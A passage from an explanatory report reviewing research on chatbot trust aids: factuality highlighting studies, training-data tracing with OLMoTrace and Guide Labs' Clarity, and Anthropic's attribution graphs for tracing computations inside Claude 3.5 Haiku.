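Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two kinds of highlight with 30 programmers, who had to correct code written by OpenAI's Codex model. The programmers worked under three conditions: no highlights, highlights on the tokens with the lowest probability, and highlights on the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit.

To estimate which tokens people would edit, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same code, six per task. A token's score was the share of these programmers who changed it. In one case, the code contained "1" where it needed "−1". The edit-based highlights marked this error, but the probability-based highlights marked the function's name, which the model could have written in other ways but wasn't necessarily wrong.

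Highlighting low-probability tokens had no benefit over showing plain code. When the highlights instead marked tokens that programmers were likely to edit, the programmers finished faster, made more targeted edits and rated the highlights as more useful. These findings don't measure whether the final program was correct.

The edit-based highlights were also close to a best case, because earlier programmers had already found the problems in the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits in code that nobody had corrected. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training it on large records of how programmers edit AI-generated code. The result is still strong evidence that the choice of signal matters, since the two kinds of highlight differed only in which tokens they marked.

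### What people say about colour scales

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on ordinary text, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an answer containing errors and a source text they were told to treat as accurate. They rated the plain answer first, then six versions that marked its factuality on a scale from red to green. The versions marked either whole phrases or smaller terms, and they coloured everything, coloured only the doubtful parts or added a number to each part.

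In the first experiment, the researchers wrote an answer about Beyoncé's films that was about half wrong and assigned the scores by hand. The second experiment used a medical question and a workplace question, and software calculated the scores by comparing each part of the altered answer with the correct original, which a real chatbot wouldn't have.

| Average rating (1–7) | Trust, first experiment | Ease of checking, first | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, second |
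|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.63 | 4.29 | 2.75 | 4.81 |
| All phrases coloured | 3.31* | 4.74* | 3.67* | 5.03 |
| Doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22* | 4.53 | 3.38* | 4.58 |
| Numbers on phrases | 3.21* | 4.38 | 3.55* | 4.51 |
| All terms coloured | 3.62* | 4.72* | 3.34* | 4.23* |
| Doubtful terms coloured | 3.49* | 4.88* | 3.18* | 4.44 |
| Numbers on terms | 3.54* | 4.32 | 2.94 | 3.57* |

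An asterisk marks a significant difference from the plain answer, in either direction. Participants liked colour on every phrase best, and trust rose with almost every design. The evidence that colours make checking easier is weaker, because in the second experiment no design was significantly better than plain text on this measure and two were significantly worse. Do and colleagues suggest that too many markings may have overwhelmed people, since the second experiment marked 17 or 39 terms per answer and the first marked ten.

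An earlier paper on the first experiment, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024), gives even clearer evidence that trust and ease of checking can move in opposite directions. When participants saw numbered references to the source text, their trust rose from 2.63 to 3.40, but their rating for ease of checking fell from 4.29 to 3.81.

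Trust rose even though the colours revealed many errors. Most participants had already noticed that the answer was inaccurate, and they may have given the system credit for flagging the errors. The few who had first rated the answer as accurate, 17 in one experiment and 13 in the other, lowered their trust on average after seeing the colours. Do and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the colours can help people calibrate their trust. But people who give an unusually high or low first rating often give a more moderate one next, so some of this drop might have happened without the colours. Everyone also saw the plain answer first, so the order could have affected the ratings.

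More importantly, neither experiment tested whether participants found more errors or made better decisions.

### Highlighting or hiding doubtful statements

Some of the programmers in the code study wondered why the AI highlighted its own mistakes instead of leaving them out. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested this alternative with 148 employees of their company, divided into five groups. Each participant read four short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which an average of 43% of the individual facts were wrong. After each one, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could use the biography and a link to the person's Wikipedia page.

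One group saw the original text. Two other groups saw it with either the doubtful or the reliable parts highlighted. For the remaining groups, the researchers removed the doubtful parts or made them vague, for example by changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s".

| | Original | Doubtful parts highlighted | Reliable parts highlighted | Doubtful parts removed | Doubtful parts made vague |
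|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the statement correctly | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |
| Opened the Wikipedia link | 58% | 37% | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Rated correctness of the biography (1–5) | 3.15 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |

Participants judged statements significantly better when the doubtful parts were missing or vague than when they were highlighted. But none of the three versions differed significantly from the original text on this measure. The difference in how often people opened the link could also be due to chance.

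The 66% is still surprising, because the highlights came from human labels that the study treated as accurate. Anyone who rejected the highlighted claims and accepted the others would have been right almost every time. Many participants evidently didn't do this. They may have taken the orange highlighting for emphasis, or not known how much to rely on it.

Hiding errors rather than highlighting them improves the answer itself, so higher trust may be justified, but readers don't get better at recognising errors. The benefit depends on the labels being right. The imperfect detector in the made-up example would remove 18 true statements along with 15 false ones and leave five errors in text that appeared error-free. Vague wording could be especially hard to notice, since nothing would mark the changed detail. Do and Geyer suggest letting users see the hidden text by moving the mouse over it,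 and they caution against applying their findings to flawed AI systems or high-stakes decisions.

### When unmarked text looks verified

The main risk of colour coding is that people will assume someone has checked the unmarked text. In the made-up example, unmarked statements are less likely than average to be false, but 3% of them still are. A reader who would otherwise have checked all 200 statements might check only the coloured ones and miss five errors. If the colouring is based on semantic entropy, those errors could include ones that the model repeats every time.

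In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels that applied to a whole answer. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Others took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it matched its source.

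Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a single chatbot answer each, with various confidence labels, source labels or no label. Among those who saw a confidence label, perceived accuracy averaged 3.77 out of 5 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. Whether the answer was correct made about as much difference (3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for incorrect ones). Both effects were small, and the label's effect didn't depend significantly on whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured opinions and didn't test coloured passages, so it is indirect evidence about what people would do with them.

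People can also react too strongly to warnings. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

One way to avoid unmarked text is to colour everything, as in the design that Do and colleagues' participants liked best, but readers may then take green to mean verified. A reassuring colour can be weak evidence, as results from *HoT* (2025) show. The paper's method highlights facts from the question that a model uses in its answer. Another model rated its confidence in each highlight, and the paper proposed showing this rating through the strength of the colour. In incorrect answers, 13.8% of the highlights received a low rating, compared with 6.0% in correct answers. But 73.0% of the highlights in incorrect answers received a high rating, almost as many as the 79.2% in correct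 ones. Pale highlights would therefore be useful warnings, but readers could infer very little from strong ones about whether the answer was right.

A better display might use different markings for statements that a source supports, statements that a source contradicts and statements that nobody has checked. It could also show the evidence when the user selects a passage. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a confidence score means and how the system calculated it. The programmers in the code study also asked for explanations, and wanted to control the threshold for highlighting. They preferred shading to exact probabilities, which can distract people and suggest more precision than the signal has.

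Professional analysts may need more elaborate tools. In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues developed and evaluated eight visual conventions for marking uncertainty in summaries written by language models, mainly for intelligence analysts. They also proposed a validation system that combines these conventions with three virtual agents to help with language analysis, and built four prototypes, one interactive and three on video. The exploratory project mainly produced designs and a framework for describing uncertainty, so it doesn't establish whether analysts would catch more errors with such a system.

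## Tracing an answer to training data with OLMoTrace and Clarity

A user who doubts a sentence in an answer may want to know where the model learned it. A link to a web page that supports the sentence doesn't show this. For example, a government survey may confirm a chatbot's claim that a lake is 90 metres deep, but if the survey was published after training ended, the model can't have learned the figure from it. The model might have learned it from a forum post instead.

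Finding what caused an answer is much harder in training data than in a document the model has just read. ContextCite can delete a sentence from such a document and rerun the model. Each training document has already changed the model's weights, as have billions of others, and nobody can simply remove its effect. OLMoTrace and Clarity instead show text that software can find quickly. OLMoTrace shows training documents that contain the same words as the answer, and Clarity shows training passages that resemble it.

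### How OLMoTrace finds and ranks matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. The tool works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is open. It supported three models at launch, and the training data for the largest, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

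The software first looks for word sequences in the answer that appear verbatim in this data. It keeps only the longest ones, so it drops "the 1962 World" if it also finds "built for the 1962 World Fair". A match can't continue past a full stop or a line break, or begin or end inside a word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a model writing about the singer Celine Dion. One match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988", and another starts with "Eurovision Song Contest". Neither contains the whole claim that she won Eurovision in 1988, and a page that contains the first could be about a different singer.

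Most matches are ordinary phrases, so OLMoTrace estimates how unusual each one is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. For example, if a match had four tokens that each made up 1% of the data, the product would be 0.01⁴, or 10⁻⁸. If another had two such tokens and a rare one that made up a millionth of the data, the product would be 10⁻¹⁰, so the shorter match would count as more unusual. The tool keeps the most unusual matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Liu and colleagues found that this led to more relevant documents than keeping the longest matches.

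For each match, the tool retrieves up to ten passages, choosing at random if there are more. It merges overlapping matches into one highlight and groups passages from the same document. It then ranks the documents against the user's prompt and the whole answer using BM25, a standard search-engine score that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. Users can click a highlight to see the documents behind it, or click a document to see which parts of the answer it matches. For most web documents, they can also find the address of the original page.

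The highlights are easy to misread in two ways. Because the tool merges overlapping matches, a continuous highlight may not appear whole in any document. For example, if a 12-word passage consists of two overlapping eight-word matches from different pages, the tool colours all 12 words. The strength of the colour reflects only how closely the best document fits the topic, but it looks like a confidence score. That fit is often poor. In a test on 98 conversations, GPT-4o judged 63.3% of the first-listed documents and 55.1% of the top five to be relevant.

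### Searching trillions of tokens in seconds

Reading the whole training set for every answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the data, sorted like a dictionary by the text that starts there.

Suppose the training data consisted only of "the cat sat on the mat". The index would have six entries in alphabetical order: "cat sat on the mat", "mat", "on the mat", "sat on the mat", "the cat sat on the mat" and "the mat". If a model writes "the cat sat down", the software looks up all four words at once and finds that they would belong just before "the cat sat on the mat". In a sorted list, the entry that shares the longest beginning with the search text must be next to this place, so the software only has to compare the search text with the two neighbouring entries. It therefore finds "the cat sat" with one lookup, without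 first trying "the" and "the cat". It does the same from every other word of the answer in parallel, then discards "cat sat" because the longer match contains it.

Each step of a lookup halves the remaining part of the index, so about 40 steps are enough for a trillion entries. Each step reads the disk twice, and the index has 12 parts, so each token in the answer requires 40 × 2 × 12 = 960 disk reads. The disks can perform 80,000 reads a second, so an answer of 100 tokens takes about 1.2 seconds. In the test on 98 conversations, the answers averaged 458 tokens, and finding the matches and retrieving the passages took an average of 4.46 seconds. The system runs without graphics processors but needs 40 terabytes of fast disk storage.

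### What a verbatim match shows

A match shows only that the text was in the model's training data. Liu and colleagues warn users against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is correct.

In one example, OLMo stated that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found ten documents with these words. The model could have learned the fact from any of them, from all of them together, or from pages that phrase it differently. In another example, OLMo solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and one step of its calculation, which gave 210, appeared verbatim in the training data. The match does not show whether the model memorised that step or learned to do such calculations from many other examples.

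Matches can still help a user check an answer, since they can open the page, read the sentence in context and judge whether the site is reliable. But the number of matches is weak evidence that an answer is true, because a popular myth would probably produce more matches than an obscure fact.

The lack of a match is also weak evidence, because a model can reproduce an idea in different words, and even renaming the variables in code can break a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top.

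### Estimating the effect of removing a document

The direct way to test whether a document caused an answer would be to train the model again without it. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

log p(answer, trained on everything) − log p(answer, trained without D) ≈ (1/n) × g_answer · H⁻¹ g_D

Here D is the document, p is the probability that the model gives the answer, and n is the number of training documents. The two g terms are gradients, which describe how small changes to the weights would affect the model's error on the answer and on the document. H, the Hessian, describes how these gradients change as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. A document gets a high score if learning from it moved the weights in a direction that made the answer more likely.

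In a made-up example, a model's only weight is the average of its 100 training numbers, which is 50. Removing one of these numbers, 149, would lower the average to 4,851 / 99 = 49, a change of −1. If error is measured as half the squared error, H is 1, and the method estimates the change as (50 − 149) / 100 = −0.99 without recomputing the average.

For a model with 32 billion weights, H is a table with 32 billion rows and 32 billion columns, or about 10²¹ numbers. Approximations can avoid writing out the full table, but each document considered still needs its own gradient, with one entry per weight. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions intractable for training sets of trillions of tokens. The estimate also assumes that training continued until no small change to the weights would reduce the error, which is at best roughly true of a language model.

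Even a perfect estimate might disappoint a user, because removing one of 10,000 pages that state the same fact would probably change almost nothing.

### A model trained to use named concepts

Guide Labs, a start-up, released the language model Steerling-8B in February 2026 and built Clarity on top of it. Most interpretability methods look for concepts in a model that is already trained. A probe, one such method, can find information in the activations that the model never uses. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), proposes making named concepts part of the model's calculation from the start.

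The company used a language model to write short labels for 44 million passages and software to group the labels into 33,732 concepts, which range from broad subjects to tones of voice. Another model then assigned these concepts to passages throughout the training data. Steerling learned to predict the concepts in each passage as well as its words. Unlike most chatbots, it writes by filling in several blanked-out tokens at a time.

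Just before Steerling scores the possible words, a concept module splits its activations into three parts:

activations = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own list of numbers, which the model multiplies by how strongly the concept is present. Because the final scoring step is linear, the score of every word splits in the same way. In a made-up answer about African animals, the score for "lion" might look like this:

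| Part | Contribution to the score of "lion" |
|---|---|
| Wildlife | +2.4 |
| African geography | +0.9 |
| All other named concepts | −0.3 |
| Unnamed concepts | +3.2 |
| Remainder | +0.8 |
| Total | 7.0 |

These figures come from the calculation that produces the word, so "Wildlife" adds 2.4 points. This is an advantage over a probe. But the parts always add up to the total because the software defines the remainder as whatever the concepts leave out. In the example, the named concepts supply only 3.0 of the 7.0 points. The unnamed concepts, which the model develops by itself during training and which far outnumber the named ones, supply more. The company's measure of how much of a prediction passes through concepts counts both kinds, so a high value doesn't mean a person could read most of the explanation.

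A name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that carries hidden information about gender. The split doesn't explain why "Wildlife" was active either, because that depends on all the layers before the concept module, which are as hard to read as in other models. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not made the whole model understandable.

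### What Clarity users can click on

*Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes Clarity as an invitation-only research preview. It looks like an ordinary chatbot with an extra panel that lists the most common concepts in the conversation. Users can click a section of an answer to see the concepts behind it and the training passages most similar to it. At the launch in June 2026, the company said it would later add a display of influential words in the prompt.

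Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept and compare the new answer with the old one. In the company's demonstration, strengthening "Marine Sea Life" adds fish to an answer about African fauna. Suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" makes a description of a computer scientist gender neutral. Plant and Guo say this makes them more confident that the chatbot can support hiring, but the demonstration only changes the wording of a description and doesn't test any hiring decision.

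Suppressing a concept is a poor test of the explanation, even though removing a real cause should change the answer. According to the technical report, suppression also directly lowers the scores of words associated with the concept, whether or not the concept contributed to the original answer. Those words could therefore disappear even if the explanation was wrong.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says that the model can trace any token it generates to its training data, but the technical report says that the system retrieves similar passages and does not claim that they influenced the answer. Like Liu and colleagues, Madsen and colleagues consider influence functions intractable at their scale.

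The search covers about 11 billion passages and compares meaning rather than exact wording, so it can find a paraphrase that OLMoTrace would miss. It could also return a passage on the same subject that contradicts the answer. Madsen and colleagues argue that the similarity scores are meaningful if they reflect how the model represents text, which is guaranteed when the same model processes both the answer and the training passages. In their system, however, a different model processed the training passages, and a small network translates Steerling's activations into that model's format. This removes the guarantee and makes the quality of the results depend on the translation.

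### Evidence from outside the company

Most of the evidence about Steerling comes from Guide Labs. The company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, reports that Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks. The six other small open models in its table averaged 57.8, and Guide Labs estimates that they used two to 16 times as much computing power. The benchmarks measure Steerling's abilities but don't test its explanations.

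The company also tested whether people recognise its concepts. Nine people saw lists of words typical of the passages assigned to a concept, and in 55% of their responses they rated the words as forming a recognisable concept. Eight people then rated how well various names fitted such lists. The company's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written and 2.72 or less for deliberately wrong ones. The names therefore seem sensible, at least for the 34 concepts in this second stage. But the word lists came from labelled training text, so the study doesn't show that a concept means the same thing inside Steerling.

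Outsiders can examine the model. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige describes running it on a local computer. A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, argues that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't drive its decisions. The concepts do contribute to the final scores by design, which answers part of this objection, but earlier layers could still determine the word first and activate suitable concepts afterwards. The post includes no experiment, so the objection should be tested independently.

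### Similar training examples and trust

Liu and colleagues report no controlled study of whether OLMoTrace helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and neither Plant and Guo nor the technical report describes one for Clarity. The closest evidence comes from a master's thesis at Hasselt University in Belgium, *Find By Idea* (Martens, 2025), which tested a tool that shows users training examples similar to their conversation.

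Martens further trained a small Llama model on 32 question-and-answer pairs about the Academy Awards, NASA projects and Nobel Prizes. The tool displayed the three most similar pairs on a podium in gold, silver and bronze, with their sources and a similarity percentage. Twenty people, most aged 18 to 26, asked the model six questions with the tool and six without, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 5. In each set of six, one question had two conflicting answers in the training data, and the model always gave the wrong one.

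| Average trust (1–5) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without a conflict | 2.99 | 4.75 |
| Questions with a conflict (wrong answers) | 3.18 | 3.06 |

Participants trusted the wrong answers significantly less than the others only when they had the tool, and Martens concludes that it made their trust more appropriate. But nearly all of the change came from higher trust in the answers without a conflict, while average trust in wrong answers barely moved. Some people noticed the conflict and gave the answer a 1, while others were unsure and gave it a 3. Many looked only at the gold example and missed a contradictory answer in silver. Some mistook the similarity percentage for the model's confidence, even after Martens explained it.

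Participants copied each answer into a form and rated it but never had to decide whether to accept it, so the study measured trust, not reliance. The setup was also close to a best case for this kind of display, because the training examples included the exact questions participants asked, which made the gold example almost an answer key. A search through billions of ordinary web passages would rarely find anything as direct.

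## Attribution graphs and the tracing of a computation inside the model

An attribution graph traces what a model did with a particular prompt, whereas a search of the training data can only show what the model may have learned. The words of the prompt are at the bottom of the graph, and the next word of the answer is at the top. Between them are concepts that were active inside the model, with arrows showing which ones strengthened or weakened others. Of all the displays meant to explain an answer, this one comes closest to a literal decision trace, because researchers calculate it from the model's activations and can test it by changing those activations.

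Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The feed-forward step in each layer contains many units called neurons, each of which computes one number. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret a model by finding out what makes each neuron respond. One likely reason, which researchers call superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

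Two neurons are enough to show the problem. Suppose a model stores three concepts as these pairs of numbers:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 1 | 0 |
| Jazz | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If only one concept is present, the pair of numbers identifies it. But neuron 1 alone can't distinguish jazz from rain, because its value is −0.5 for both.

A feature is a direction in the activations, such as (−0.5, 0.87) for two neurons, and it usually involves many neurons at once. To find features, researchers train a sparse dictionary, which is a long list of directions chosen so that adding up just a few of them closely approximates any activation. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They name a feature after training, mainly by reading passages in which it is strongly active. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with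 an average of 235 active at each token.

### Replacing part of the model

The most common sparse dictionary, a sparse autoencoder, describes the activations at one point in the model but not how the model computes the next activations from them. Ameisen and colleagues instead used a transcoder, which is trained to produce the same output as a feed-forward step from the same input, using features. In their version, a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones.

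Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first sum runs over the layers, where y is the real output of the feed-forward step and ŷ is the imitation. The second sum runs over all the features, where aᵢ is the activity of feature i, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the size of what it adds to the output per unit of activity, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so an inactive feature adds nothing to the total and a strongly active one adds about λ.

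Suppose λ is 0.1, so that each active feature adds 0.1 to the total. If three features describe an activation with an error of 0.2, the total is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Using 20 features might reduce the error to 0.05, but the total would be 0.05 + 2 = 2.05. Training therefore favours the shorter, less exact description, which makes the features easier to read but leaves part of the computation unexplained.

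A model rebuilt with transcoders imitates the original only roughly. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted their largest transcoder for the feed-forward steps of an 18-layer research model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence, so this figure is a poor guide to easy predictions. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

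Letting features act across layers can also hide steps in the model's computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it would omit a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other if the original model uses one.

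### From a prompt to a graph

To study a particular prompt, the software first corrects the imitation. At each layer and token, it adds an error term equal to whatever the features failed to reproduce. It also copies the attention weights from the original model's run and holds them fixed. The corrected imitation then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only for that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. The match is not evidence that the two work in the same way, because the error terms guarantee it, much as the remainder in Clarity guarantees that the parts of a word's score add up.

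With attention fixed, the link from a source feature s to a target feature t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activity of the source on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection, which the software calculates from the weights and the fixed attention. The links into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a threshold of 3 and receives these inputs:

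| Source | Activity | Connection | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| "State" | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "Foreign cities" | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 4.4 |

The total is above 3, so "Texas" is active. Without "Dallas", the total would be 1.2 and "Texas" would be inactive. The error term also adds to the total, but nobody can tell what that term represents.

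A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so the software estimates how much each node (a feature, prompt token or error term) influences the output through all possible paths, and removes the weakest nodes. The default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduce the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. Removing more nodes makes a graph easier to read but less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87 out of 1, while one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

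A researcher then groups features that play the same role and gives each group a name. For example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter, D, mattered for completing an acronym. This step depends on judgement, and experts can get it wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a feature that detects a 6 and a 9 in the final digits for one that represents sums ending in 5, even though they were studying simple addition and could check every case.

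The graph describes the corrected copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening a group of features in the original and checking whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model might have identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

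The graph contained a group of "Texas" features, although the word Texas does not appear in the prompt. "Dallas" features activated this group, and "capital" features activated another group that promotes naming a capital. These two groups together activated a group that promotes the word "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasoned in two steps but also used a shortcut.

They chose and named the groups before running these tests on the original model:

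| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives a word that is not a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The "California" features came from a similar prompt about Oakland. The swap is strong evidence because it changed the intermediate step while the prompt still said Dallas, and the answer changed to match. Some other replacements also worked, but features for places that are not US states had to be activated more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the answer, because their intervention method guarantees some of the effects on other features.

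Researchers wrote the summary "The model placed Dallas in Texas and then named the capital of Texas" after interpreting a much larger graph. An end user could easily follow that sentence, but other computations don't reduce to familiar steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum at around 92, another computes its last digit as 5, and the two combine to give 95. If researchers suppress the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answers 98. Someone who learned to add by carrying digits would not recognise this procedure and could not check it the way they could check a written calculation in a reasoning trace.

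### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published examples are successful cases, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

Sometimes almost all the nodes for part of a prompt are error terms. In one test, a user asked Claude to write malicious software but scrambled the spelling and capital letters, and Claude refused. The nodes for the scrambled words were almost all error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

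A more basic gap is that the graph shows what information attention moves from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. For example, when Claude correctly answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with option B, 1945, the graph shows that it wrote "B" because of a feature for words that follow "(b)", but not how it identified 1945 as the correct year. Many users' questions are also about why a chatbot chose one option over another, such as a hotel or a document, and a graph could miss the crucial step in all of these cases.

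Graphs also show only active features by default. In their study of hallucinations, Lindsey and colleagues found features for declining to answer, which the model normally suppresses when it recognises a name. To explain why a model invents facts about an unfamiliar person, a graph would have to show why these features were inactive. Researchers can add inactive features, but they first have to guess which of the millions might matter.

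The original model broadly behaves as the graphs predict. The estimated influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of suppressing the first. But when Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the corrected copy, the results were reasonably similar one layer later and then increasingly diverged in later layers. A long chain of arrows is therefore less reliable than a single arrow.

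### Faster labelling and more complete graphs

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that a researcher takes one to two hours to label a graph by hand. Each graph explains only one token, so labelling the graphs for every token in a 400-token answer would take 400 to 800 hours.

Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe the features and sort them into groups, which cost about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for one with about 585 features. At those prices, labelling a graph for each token of a 400-token answer would cost $20 to $240. Their graphs came from Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion weights, and larger models might need more features.

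They tested the method on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half involving US states and half involving countries. In 97 cases, it found a group for the intermediate place. Suppressing this group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and strengthening it raised that probability. But on arithmetic questions, the labels were too coarse to capture the known steps. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. Another model picked the ten most promising, and the researchers found two of these interesting.

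Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used fixed rules to group features. Their software tests how each feature responds to a few related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and classifies it by the words at which it responds. They compared the results with a human-labelled graph for the Dallas question in Gemma-2-2B.

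| | Labelled by people | Labelled by software |
|---|---|---|
| Features included | 21 | 458 |
| Named groups | 5 | 8 |
| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the graph's nodes comes from labelled features, giving more weight to nodes that matter for the answer. Replacement is stricter because it measures how much of the influence from the prompt to the answer flows through labelled features. By this measure, the diagram with five named groups left out 70% of the influence. The software's version left out 47%, but a reader would have to trust the labels of 458 features, out of an original 1,182.

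The extra features hardly improved control over the model. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer for each of the other 49 states to "Austin". They succeeded for 40 states with the software's groups and 38 with the groups labelled by people, while random features never worked. A small graph can therefore show how to change an answer while leaving out most of the computation behind it.

Across all pairs of states, the software's groups redirected the answer in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for random features. The rate fell to 41.7% for questions about company founders and 18.9% for questions about painters' first names. All these rates are somewhat inflated, because a swap counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked, and the software also searched for a suitable strength.

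Drawing a graph requires a trained transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one would take about 210 hours on an H100, a specialised AI processor, for a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, and 3,844 hours for a model with 9 billion weights. The same transcoder can be used for any number of graphs, but a company would presumably have to repeat much of the training for each new model.

Applying the method to new kinds of model also still requires experts. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended it to Gemma 3 4B, which processes images as well as text, and relied on people to derive the final circuit from each graph.

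### Public tools and the expertise they assume

Anyone can explore some of these graphs on Neuronpedia, a website that displays features and attribution graphs for selected models. Users can click through a graph, read text that activates a feature and group features without writing code. But they have to decide what a feature means and whether an arrow is important. Lindsey and colleagues describe Anthropic's similar interface as fairly complex and say it takes time to become proficient.

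The open-source Python package *circuit-tracer* offers more control. According to its page on PyPI, a public index of Python software, it can calculate a graph, display it in a browser for labelling, and set features to new values to see how the output changes. Changing feature values lets a researcher repeat the Texas experiment on an open model. The package requires programming skills and a model with trained transcoders. Users who want to train their own transcoders can use the library from *CLT-Forge* (2026), which supports cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs.

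InTraVisTo (Inside Transformer Visualisation Tool) converts the activations at each layer into words from the model's vocabulary, without using sparse features, and draws the flow of information between components as bands of varying width. A reader might see a word such as "Texas" appear in the middle layers before "Austin" appears near the end. These words are only a rough guide, because the scoring step that produces them normally receives activations from the last layer. The tool is designed for researchers, and its diagrams make little sense to someone who doesn't know what attention and feed-forward steps do.

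| Tool | What a person can do | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Explore features and graphs in a browser | Ability to interpret features and links |
| Circuit tracer | Create graphs for open models and test them | Programming, trained transcoders and knowledge of the method |
| InTraVisTo | Follow activations and information flow through the layers | Knowledge of how a Transformer works |

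All three need a model's activations, so users can't apply them to an answer from a commercial chatbot. They could run the same question through an open model, but the resulting graph would explain the open model's answer.

### Turning activations into text

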